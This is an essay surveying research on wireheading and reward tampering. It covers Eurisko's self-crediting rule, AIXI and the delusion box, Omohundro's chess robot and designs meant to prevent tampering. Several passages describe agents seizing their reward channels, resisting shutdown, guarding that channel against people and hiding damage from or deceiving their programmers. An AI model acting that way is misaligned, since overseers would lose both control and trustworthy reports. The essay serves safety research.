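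Yudkowsky applies this to a subgoal that, by the AI's own estimate, has a 90% chance of leading to the goal it serves. If the AI changed the stored figure to 100%, it would put more effort into that subgoal, so the change looks helpful to anyone who considers the subgoal alone. But if the AI has another route to the same goal with a 95% chance of success, the inflated figure would make it choose the first route instead, lowering its chance of success from 95% to 90%. An AI that looks only one step ahead may miss this. Once it looks far enough ahead to see the effect on its other goals, it no longer has a reason to make the change.

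Yudkowsky concludes that a moderately mature AI would recognise results like Eurisko's as bad. He therefore classes the failure as a "non-malicious mistake", his term for a case where a goal system simply fails to achieve its own final goals. Another example is putting on shoes before socks. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as intelligence increases.

He wants an AI to avoid changing its goal system until it can predict the results. Any action whose description refers directly to the goal system should trigger a closer check, just as dropping a refrigerator from a window calls for more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. If the AI isn't clever enough to carry out the check, it should do nothing. In practice this has the same effect as Lenat's ban, but the AI obeys because its programmers have told it that such changes are probably harmful. The ban can be relaxed as the AI's predictions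 improve.

This check could miss a rule like H59, which changed a list of discoverers. That change looks like ordinary bookkeeping, so a check that looked only for direct references to worth would have let it through. To catch such a rule, the AI would need to know which of its records affect the score.

The label "non-malicious mistake" also covers only part of wireheading. Yudkowsky excludes any case in which the AI's final goals change, yet elsewhere he describes a wireheading AI as one that has started to value an indicator instead of the thing it indicates. The two descriptions are consistent if they apply to different times. The change is a mistake by the standard of the goals the AI had before it, but not by the standard of the goal it has afterwards. Foresight can prevent the change but can't reverse it once the AI values the indicator.

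### Wisdom tournaments

Just before discussing H59, Yudkowsky proposes "wisdom tournaments". He suspects that people owe much of their wisdom to their stupidity, and asks whether anyone would have needed to invent science if people weren't so biased. An AI with no such faults might never develop the habits that correct them. He therefore suggests that the AI work out how it would have behaved with less knowledge, false beliefs or tempting excuses to do harm. If it would have failed, it looks for a general method that it could plausibly have had at the time and that would have led to the right answer.

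He thought running a deliberately damaged copy of the AI was far too dangerous. His tentative alternative was a "shadowself", an imagined version whose every thought the real AI could see and stop. He intended the tournaments to strengthen an AI's reasoning and to test whether its good intentions would survive surprises. To cure wireheading, he relied instead on predicting consequences and on the distinction between goals and their representation. "Wisdom" in the tournaments' name is closest in meaning to monitoring one's own reasoning well.

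### Whether Eurisko was unwise

Yudkowsky attributes Eurisko's faults to a search with very little intelligence behind it, and he doesn't call the program unwise. His argument is about what a more mature AI would do. Lenat comes closer to calling it unwise, though he seems to be half joking, when he describes the experiment that led to the second fault as "daring but ill-advised", since Eurisko was running that experiment.

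H59 was a mistake by Eurisko's own standards only if it violated a standard Eurisko had. Yudkowsky's ideal AI has final goals and a central process that judges every action by them. Lenat describes Eurisko's lists of tasks, the reasons for doing them and many worths, but he doesn't say what the worths were for. If Eurisko had looked further ahead, it would have foreseen H59 with a very high score, and it had no higher goal by which to judge that outcome as bad.

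"Malfunction" isn't quite the right word either. Eurisko let rules write in slots, and it raised the worth of rules that seemed to have made good discoveries. Lenat mentions no check on the list of discoverers that should have stopped H59 from taking credit, and he puts "bugs" in quotation marks when he introduces the two faults. The program ran as written and failed only at what Lenat had built it to do. Since that goal was Lenat's, Eurisko can't have been imprudent about its own ends.

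It is harder to say whether Eurisko could represent the difference between the signal and what it stood for. It did distinguish things from its records of them. The unit for energy guns had one number for how useful the guns were to a ship and another for how useful the unit had been to Eurisko. But Eurisko had no way to compare a rule's worth with the value of the work the rule had really done. The checks that caught the bad version of H12 depended on records of performance, and H59 had corrupted records of that kind. Lenat noticed the problem because he couldn't understand why the score was so high. He also thought that a lack of common sense helped Eurisko find fleets no human player would have considered. The same lack probably left it unable to detect anything suspicious in H59.

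More intelligence would help an AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes, because it would see sooner that a false score leads to bad decisions. Eurisko wouldn't have benefited from more intelligence unless Lenat had also given it a goal beyond its scores, and cleverer rules might have got around more of his safeguards. But in Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario for his own design, a young AI wrecks its goal system through an innocent error before it is clever enough to look for such errors, and by the time anyone might notice, it is clever enough to hide the damage from its programmers.

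## The ideal reward maximiser offered control of its own inputs

Eurisko found a way to inflate a score without planning to. AIXI, by contrast, is a mathematical model of an agent that plans perfectly, given its beliefs, and whose only goal is to maximise its reward signal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation it requires, but researchers use it to work out what an ideal reward maximiser would do. Several have concluded that it would take over its own reward channel.

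### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, together with a reward $r_k$. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

AIXI begins with almost no knowledge of its environment. Its possible descriptions of the world are all the computer programs that could have produced its experience so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, and discards a program as soon as it makes a wrong prediction. AIXI then considers everything it could do until the end of its life, and takes the next action that leads to the most reward on average across the remaining programs.

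Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all this into one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The last sum covers every program that would output a particular series of observations and rewards in response to a particular series of actions. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves it. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last cycle, $m$. The alternating sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima represent AIXI making the best choice it can at every later cycle.

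In AIXI's formula, a reward is a number that a program outputs, so a reward for good work is no different from one that AIXI has arranged for itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping that it will work out what they want. But AIXI would get more reward by controlling the button than by pleasing the programmers, so it would use its intelligence to get control, and it might behave well until it had the chance.

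### A measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises

Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence informally as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns that definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\mu$ is one environment. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The agent's intelligence,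 $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is its expected reward summed over all these environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can do only one fairly complex thing. A basic program that learns by keeping a table of which actions were rewarded scores higher. AIXI gets the highest score possible, though *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this requires the measure and AIXI to use the same universal computer.

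That proviso is a weakness, because the choice of computer determines which environments count as simple, and therefore what AIXI believes before it has observed anything. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice highly nontrivial. Bad starting beliefs can cripple such an agent, as Aslanides showed with a small simulation in *AIXIJS* (2016). He made an agent nearly certain that the squares around it were traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever if it fell into a trap, but only 1 point a step if it waited, so it stayed in its corner for the whole run. There were no traps, but the agent never moved to a neighbouring square to find out.

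### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could edit their own inputs. They imagined a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and also a short program, $d_t$, for the box to run. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

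$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box's program leaves the agent's inputs unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that overwrites the reward, or everything the agent sees. The box represents any practical way of doing this, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says the box "in a sense" formalises wireheading.

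Suppose an agent runs for 100 steps and can get a reward of 0.6 per step by doing its task, for a total of 60. Reaching the box takes 5 steps with no reward, after which the agent can give itself a reward of 1 per step for the remaining 95. A reward maximiser goes to the box because 95 is more than 60.

Whether the agent chooses the box depends on how far ahead it looks. With $n$ steps left, the box yields a reward of $n - 5$ and honest work yields $0.6n$, so the box is better only if $n$ is at least 13. An agent that looks ten steps ahead expects 5 from the box and 6 from work, so it keeps working. Looking further ahead stopped Yudkowsky's AI from inflating its own figures, because a false figure would have led to the loss of something it wanted. This agent can take the false reward without giving up anything it wants, so when it looks further ahead, it only sees how much it has to gain.

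The agent doesn't need to be sure the box exists, either. Let $p$ be the probability that it does. If the agent goes to look and finds nothing, it has lost 5 steps and can still earn 57. So it should go if $95p + 57(1-p) > 60$, which is true when $p$ is above about 8%.

Ring and Orseau derive a more cautious threshold by making the comparison as unfavourable to the box as they can. They assume that an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there gets nothing, and that honest work in a world without a box might pay the full 1 a step. If $P$ is the probability of a box and $\bar r$ is the average reward for honest work in a world that has one, then using the box is worth more than $P$ and ignoring it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent must therefore use the box once

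$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.6$, the threshold is about 71%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become sufficiently confident. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and Hibbard remarks that these are not complete proofs. But the argument for the reward seeker requires little more than arithmetic.

### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but score their futures differently. One of them, the reward seeker in the example above, sets its reward to 1 and leaves the rest of its observations unchanged.

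The goal seeker gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. Since only the observations count, it programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that would pass for success. If the real goal is ten steps away and the fake sequence takes three, then by Ring and Orseau's inequality the agent prefers the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 128.

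The prediction seeker scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, so the agent would make many errors learning to predict it. It would make fewer errors learning that the box exists, and it could then have the box show it something it can always predict, such as an endless row of zeros.

Only the knowledge seeker avoids the box. It seeks the history of observations that its starting beliefs made least probable, because such a history rules out the most candidate descriptions of the world. The agent can learn little from observations it has programmed itself, except that it has a box. Ring and Orseau argue that a version of this agent that already knows its environment won't use the box consistently. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave in much the same way.

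They also compare the box with drugs and find that the reward seeker is less like a human drug user than it first appears. It can still reason, and it still sees the world as it is, except for its reward. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace what they see, so they can no longer observe the world. "Delusion" describes those two well, but the reward seeker knows that its reward is false because it wrote the program that makes it so.

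### A demonstration in a web browser

For his master's thesis, Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a collection of simulations that run in a web browser. His agents are small approximations of AIXI that choose among a limited set of possible worlds. Most of them search a maze for a square that dispenses reward.

To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue square that changes the agent's sensors. Once the agent visits it, the reward in every observation becomes the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as usual until the blue square is within that range, then abandons the search and goes straight to the square. Afterwards it has no incentive to do anything useful, because every action brings the same reward. Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational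 thing a reward learner can do.

The demonstration illustrates this claim but doesn't test it. The agent headed for the blue square before it had stood on it, so its model of the maze must already have included what the square did. The reward was also so large that an agent looking only six steps ahead could tell it was worth pursuing, which wouldn't be true in the 100-step example. The demonstration doesn't address the harder problem of how an agent might discover such an opportunity for itself.

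### Why a reward seeker would guard the box

The agent in the maze becomes idle because nothing there can take its reward away. Ring and Orseau's other main result is about a world where the agent can lose its reward.

The original AIXI can't reason properly about being offered control of its own inputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI believes it acts on its environment from outside, as a person plays a video game by watching a screen and pressing buttons. It can learn that some situations bring no reward, but it assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite how it chooses. Newer versions drop this assumption. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of one that can model agents as powerful as itself, though it still requires unlimited computing power.

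Ring and Orseau dealt with the problem by putting the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They defined a "survival agent", which scores 1 for every step on which its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. To compare it with the reward seeker, they took a special case in which the only program that can replace the agent's own is a simpleton that always takes the same action and makes the box put out zeros. A reward seeker that has set up the box therefore receives 1 on exactly the steps when its own program is still running. The two agents score every future identically, so the same behaviour is best for both.

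The special case is narrow, but Ring and Orseau argue that reward seekers with access to such a box would behave like this under a wide range of reasonable conditions. The 100-step example supports them. Suppose that before each payment from the box there is a 1% chance that someone switches the agent off permanently, while working carries no such risk. The expected reward from the box drops from 95 to about 61, barely more than the 60 from working. With a 2% risk, the expected reward from the box drops to about 42, so working is better.

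Hutter asked in 2012 whether a robot with AIXI for a brain would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He answered that it probably wouldn't, because it would die and collect little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for another view. He is right about the agent in the example when the risk is 2%. But an agent that can eliminate the risk goes back to 95, and once the box supplies its reward, it can devote all its actions in the world to protecting itself. Hutter's answer therefore holds only for an agent too weak to make itself safe. He later seems to have moved closer to the other view. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) say that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to short-circuit their reward sensors, and propose that agents treat reward as evidence of what to value.

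The other agents would find survival harder. A goal seeker might look for a safe place before using the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest it could do so by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. A prediction seeker can't watch for danger without seeing things it fails to predict.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent trying to maximise reward. An agent that expects to be able to tamper one day already has a reason to keep itself running and to deceive people who might stop it.

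### Whether the highest score still means intelligence

By Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that uses the box is more intelligent than one that refuses. A world with a delusion box is computable, so it is included in the measure's sum over computable environments. Dividing every reward in the 100-step example by 100 keeps the total within the measure's limit, and an agent that uses the box then earns 0.95 while an honest one earns 0.60. *Universal Intelligence* explicitly sets aside how an agent works inside and defines intelligence only by how well it performs.

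The measure treats reward as a sign that the agent has succeeded at something, but Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* concedes that the framework "would become meaningless" if the agent had complete control over its rewards, since a perfect agent could give itself the maximum. The paper suggests that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. Its remedy is a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world. This gives the reward a clearer meaning but isn't enough to protect it, because the goal system would need sensors and a connection to the agent, which are among the parts of the reward channel that Everitt and colleagues list as open to tampering.

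*Universal Intelligence* also describes a very complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Every strategy is then equally good, including doing nothing. An agent inside a safe delusion box is in the same position. If it had started there, it would have collected 100 without any ability, more than the 95 collected by the agent that had to find its way to the box.

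The agent may still be highly intelligent, since finding the box took some skill and defending it against people who want to close it might take a great deal. But its reward is no longer evidence of that intelligence. A long series of ones doesn't show, for example, whether the agent could design a bridge.

### Whether the knowledge seeker is wise

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents whose goal is to learn about the world itself. All four plan in the same way and know the same things about the box, but they have different utility functions. If the knowledge seeker had the reward seeker's utility function, it would use the box too, with the same understanding of what it was doing.

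Ring and Orseau describe their knowledge-seeking agent as choosing actions that make its inputs as unpredictable as possible. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that noise distracts such agents, called entropy seekers. A stream of coin tosses is always unpredictable, so it keeps their score high without teaching them anything about the world. By the same reasoning, a delusion box that could produce truly random observations might attract the knowledge seeker after all.

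Aslanides observed this in a maze where the only source of noise was a reward dispenser that worked at random, 75% of the time. Two kinds of entropy seeker stayed on the dispenser once they found it, and explored about 66% of the maze on average. They also collected more reward than the agent that was trying to maximise reward, which Aslanides couldn't explain and thought might be due to a bug. Another type of knowledge seeker values only what it expects to learn about which world it is in, so it places no value on known noise. It explored about 77% of the same maze, and nearly all of it when it used a different model that left more to learn.

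An entropy seeker on a noisy square hasn't wireheaded, because its senses work properly and it hasn't tampered with them. It has scored well on a measure that doesn't capture what its designers meant by knowledge. The agent that ignores noise avoids this thanks to its designers, who wrote a better definition.

The knowledge seeker is still arguably wise in the sense of having good ends. Nozick thought that contact with reality was one thing people would miss in the experience machine, and the knowledge seeker is the only one of the four agents with a reason to keep that contact. But this end is very narrow. Hibbard, who would rather have agents score their model of the world than their observations, objects that knowledge seekers are too specialised to help with most of the things people want from AI. The knowledge seeker's utility function also gives it no reason to care whether its experiments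 hurt anyone.

### The four questions applied to the reward seeker

AIXI can't malfunction by choosing the box, because its formula defines it and an agent that chose otherwise would not be AIXI. Ring and Orseau say that an agent with a shortcut like this is, from its own point of view, "just doing its job".

A reward maximiser that wireheads fails to achieve its designers' goal, which was the work the reward was meant to encourage. By its own standard it has done very well, so it is hard to call it imprudent. It would be imprudent to enter the box at a 2% risk of shutdown when it could have made the box safe first, but that is a criticism only of how it wireheads. If the original AIXI made this mistake because it couldn't represent a change to its own program, the fault would be in its model of the world.

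The reward seeker can also distinguish the signal from what it stands for. In Ring and Orseau's special case, it even receives information about the true reward alongside the false one, but it would use that information only to help keep the box running. Better monitoring of its own reasoning wouldn't change its choice, because that reasoning contains no error. One could call it unwise only in the demanding sense of wisdom, which requires choosing good ends.

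A more capable reward maximiser is more likely to take control of its inputs. In the 100-step example, the agent that looks ten steps ahead does the work its designers wanted only because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find the greater reward from controlling its inputs.

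## The chess machine that could edit its own count of wins

AIXI takes over its reward channel because it is defined to maximize only reward. Several researchers have argued that an agent that plans just as well but cares about something outside the channel would leave the channel alone or even defend it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption. He calls these "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted.

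In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about that paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess-playing robot with a register, a small piece of memory that holds the number of games it has won. If its designers give it the goal "make this register as big as possible", part of its program may find that it can raise the number without playing. Omohundro compares this to the rat pressing its lever. He says the problem doesn't arise if the designers instead define the goal by what they want to happen in the world.

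### Two ways to score a plan

Suppose the robot has time for 500 games. It can play them honestly and expect to win 300, or it can write 1,000,000 into the register and never play again.

| Plan | Number in the register | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 300 | 300 |
| Edit the register | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Let $P(s \mid a)$ be the probability that plan $a$ leads to outcome $s$. In that outcome the register shows $C(s)$, and the robot has really won $W(s)$ games. A robot built to maximise the register chooses

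$$a_C = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, C(s),$$

while a robot built to maximise wins chooses

$$a_W = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, W(s).$$

The two robots can be equally intelligent and make the same predictions. Both know that editing wins no games. The first edits because 1,000,000 is more than 300, and the second plays because 300 is more than 0. A bigger number wouldn't change the second robot's choice, since $C$ doesn't appear in its formula. Even if a failed attempt left the first robot with nothing, it would still edit as long as its chance of success was above 0.03%.

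The second robot might also be able to change the register in a moment and then play all 500 games. Whether it has a reason to leave the register alone depends on what it uses it for. Suppose it knows two openings, one that wins 60% of games and one that wins 50%, and learns which is better by watching how fast the count rises. With an accurate count, it soon settles on the better opening and wins close to 300 games. With a false count, it can't tell them apart, so it plays each half the time and wins about 275. The robot therefore wins about 25 more games with an accurate register, which gives it a reason not to alter the number and to stop anyone else from doing so. Yudkowsky's argument about inflated subgoals worked the same way. A robot that never consulted its register would have no such reason to protect it.

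### A pill that changes what one wants

A robot that can edit its register may also be able to edit its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. He writes that the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, even though he would be satisfied afterwards, because he knows that he would then probably kill people and he doesn't want that now. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky says that he wouldn't enter a simulated world even if a pill could make him forget it was simulated, because that isn't where he is trying to steer the future.

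Hibbard has a more everyday example. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He values both now, so he counts the change as a loss.

An agent that judges every change by its current goal can still have reason to change that goal. Omohundro's talk gives three exceptions. One is an agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function has the value zero. Another is an agent that deletes part of a very large utility function to save memory. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that adds a desire for costly revenge and shows it to its rivals to deter them. He later added that a system might accept a new goal if the alternative was being shut down. For example, a chess robot that expects 150 wins if it takes up checkers and none if its owners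 unplug it should take up checkers.

Sticking to its goal doesn't make a robot safe. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would also try to stop people from unplugging it, since an unplugged robot wins no games, and he compares it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He ends the talk by hoping that designers who include human values can build systems with wisdom as well as intelligence. Wisdom in this sense means having good goals, and a robot can lack it even if it never edits its count of wins.

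### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the reasoning behind the pill to reinforcement learning. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any of their own code. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the settings of the reward function at that step. A standard agent at step $k$ tries to maximise

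$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step. It can raise this total by changing the later settings so that almost anything earns a high reward. Schmidhuber's agent uses the settings it has when it makes the plan:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k).$$

It can't gain by relaxing the later settings because they no longer appear in the sum.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. A user standing in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent walks past, and the agent can also flip the settings itself on certain squares. A standard agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds valuable and then collecting both.

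An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour leaves the settings alone, avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. This protects its goal, but the goal was a mistake. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version, which plans on the false assumption that its current function will control all its later actions. Because of that assumption, it sees no benefit in avoiding the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

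To rule out other reasons for tampering, Everitt and colleagues need assumptions that exclude some of Omohundro's exceptions. They assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly, the way a desire for revenge does when a rival sees it and backs off. They also assume that it scores the state of the world and not its own settings, which excludes the function that values being zero. For the agent that foresees its later behaviour, they also assume that the settings carry no information about what will happen next.

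A chess robot that judges its options by its current utility function will avoid wireheading only if that function is about the games themselves. If its current goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins, it will edit the register and then protect that goal from anyone who wants it to care about chess.

### Goals about games, from an agent that sees only readings

A robot has no direct access to the games it has won, only to camera images, memories and the number in its register. In 2011, the AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent called an observation-utility maximiser, which applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations instead of adding up rewards. If such a robot edits its register, the edit is part of that history, so the utility function can give a low score to a reading of 1,000,000 that follows tampering and a high score to a reading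 of 300 that follows 300 checkmates.

Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, because the function can reward the agent for acting that way. In one of their grids, the function would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right steps in advance could program them directly. Designers need a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it.

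Hibbard suggests computing utility in two steps. The agent builds a model of the world from its actions and observations, then scores what the model represents. For example, Hibbard can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about how they are.

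One of Hibbard's examples is small enough to check by hand. A hidden switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one, which may be the same as before. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. It normally sees the switch, but it can replace what it sees with anything it likes. If it watches honestly, it gets three predictions in four right and has to guess the other, so its average score is

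$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875.$$

If the agent permanently replaces its view, it loses track of the switch and its average score falls to 0.5. A false picture doesn't help, because the agent scores its predictions against its best estimate of the switch, not the picture. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker scores itself on what it sees, so it would choose a picture that never changes.

Hibbard says he has shown this through examples but hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe it. He proves that his agent won't rewrite its utility function, assuming that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

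His design also depends on the agent matching its goal to the right part of its world model. A designer might write "1 when John Smith is healthy" before the agent knows anything about the world, and the agent must later work out which part of its model represents John Smith's health. If a chess robot matched "games won" to its register instead of to its games, it would maximise the register. Later training can also break a correct match. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that stores 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reversed the order of the two numbers, the same reward function would favour the opposite behaviour.

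### Learning a goal from evidence the agent can fake

Many goals are too vague for anyone to write down, so designers may want an agent to learn what they value. Dewey's answer was the value learner, which has a set of candidate utility functions and revises their probabilities as it gains experience. If $h$ is a possible complete history, the agent scores action $a$ as

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

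where $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history.

The agent scores an action by the values it would hold afterwards, which looks like the mistake that Gandhi avoided. The post *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone that has to consider what it will later know about its customer's wishes. According to the post, a value learner still can't wirehead in the traditional sense, because a rule fixed in advance determines which experiences count as evidence about the goal, and physically overwriting the stored values doesn't count.

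Such an agent might still fake the experiences that do count. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when agents that learn values have a reason to steer what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent with no such reason. Everitt and Hutter give a chess example in which the agent doesn't know whether it is supposed to win or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false one, under which a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both.

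The agent can lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. If it treats that reading as accurate, it becomes certain that the false utility function is right, since only that function gives 1 for a loss. It therefore values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position, and throws the game. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that, without further restrictions, their value learner is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser.

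They fix this with a restriction on the agent's actions. The agent makes two predictions about every state $s$. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will report reward $r$, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability, given its present beliefs about the goal, that $r$ is what the state is really worth. It may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state to which the action might lead. If the agent fixes the sensor and then loses, the sensor is certain to report 1, but the probability that a loss is really worth 1 is only 1/3. The restriction therefore rules that action out. An honest loss is allowed, but the agent now values it at

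$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3},$$

which is worse than a neutral position, so it doesn't throw the game.

Designers don't have to list the kinds of tampering the agent must avoid. In Everitt and Hutter's 20-state simulation, the reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest value. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

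The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, that at least one action passes the test, and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt and Hutter also warn about candidate utility functions that equate utility with the sensor's reading. Such a function fits every reading, so no evidence can count against it, and an agent that gave it enough weight could still wirehead.

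The restriction has something in common with wisdom, in the sense of monitoring one's own reasoning, although Everitt and Hutter don't describe it that way. They compare tampering to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Someone who concluded from the picture that there was milk in the fridge would be reasoning badly, regardless of what he wanted. The unrestricted learner makes the same error about its own goal. However, the designers had to supply the restriction, and without it the agent would readily accept the false evidence.

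### When editing the counter is a mistake

If a robot that cares about winning at chess edits its count of wins and stops playing, it has won no games when it could have won 300. It has failed by its own standard, regardless of what its designers wanted or whether there is an objective truth about good ends. This is the strongest reason to call wireheading a mistake of judgement.

A robot that maximises wins could make this mistake if it estimated its wins by reading the register and didn't understand that editing the register would stop it from tracking real wins. It would predict that the edit would produce 1,000,000 wins, so it would make the edit. That choice would follow correctly from the prediction, but the prediction would be badly wrong, and a better model of the world would correct it.

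The argument therefore makes it hard to call a very capable wireheader foolish. The better an agent that cares about chess understands its register, the less likely it is to make the mistake of editing it. If a highly capable agent knows that editing will win no games and edits anyway, it probably never cared about winning, in which case it hasn't made that mistake.

So much depends on which kind of agent people build. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximisers aside and considers advanced AI whose utility function values states of affairs. One of its reasons is that reward maximisers may never become superintelligent, since they don't model themselves and so can't protect or improve their own hardware. That may be true of some designs, but Ring and Orseau's reward seeker had a strong reason to protect itself once it had a secure source of reward. The chess argument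 shows how a robot that cares about games would behave, which is enough to refute the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent will prefer hacking its reward to doing its task. It doesn't show that training will produce such a robot.

### A part that fools the whole

Armstrong has suggested that an agent with a goal about the world might still wirehead if one part of it became much more capable than the rest. He imagines an AI with separate parts for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting their results, scoring them and choosing the plan with the highest score. If the choosing part became very good at obtaining high scores, it might choose plans that made the scoring part give higher scores in future, or rewire the scoring part and then guard it.

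One reader asked why anyone would train the choosing part to get high scores in the future rather than to make the best choice now. The reader also pointed out that the scoring part would have to approve any plan to modify one of the parts. In the chess robot, the scoring part would predict that relaxed standards would lead to fewer wins, so it would give the plan a low score.

This is a good reply if the choosing part picks whatever scores highest today. But designers might train it on the total of its scores over a long period, perhaps to make it plan ahead. It would then have learned to maximise a signal, making it a small reward maximiser inside the robot. When that part rewired the scorer, it would succeed by its own standard while the robot failed at chess. Whether the robot made a mistake would depend on whether "the robot" means the whole machine or the part that controls it.

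### Too dim to cheat or too clever to want to

In an essay, Brian Tomasik (2014) suggests that wireheading may be uncommon because most agents are either too stupid to manage it or clever enough to see what they would lose. An animal running from a predator can't make itself believe it is relaxing on a beach, because it has no direct control over its beliefs. A more sophisticated agent might have that control, but it would judge any change by its existing beliefs and values before making it.

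Tomasik applies this to Nozick's experience machine. He describes a parent who gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and the happiness of each of her two children a weight of 0.5. Suppose her happiness is now 6 out of 10 and each child's is 8, for a weighted total of 14. In the machine hers would rise to 10, but without her each child's would fall to 3, for a total of 13. She would believe that everyone was perfectly happy, for a total of 20, but she stays out because she compares the actual totals, 13 and 14. If she gave each child a weight of only 0.25, the totals would be 11.5 in the machine and 10 outside it, and she would go in. She would understand the machine equally well in both cases, so her refusal depends on how much she cares about her children as well as on her intelligence.

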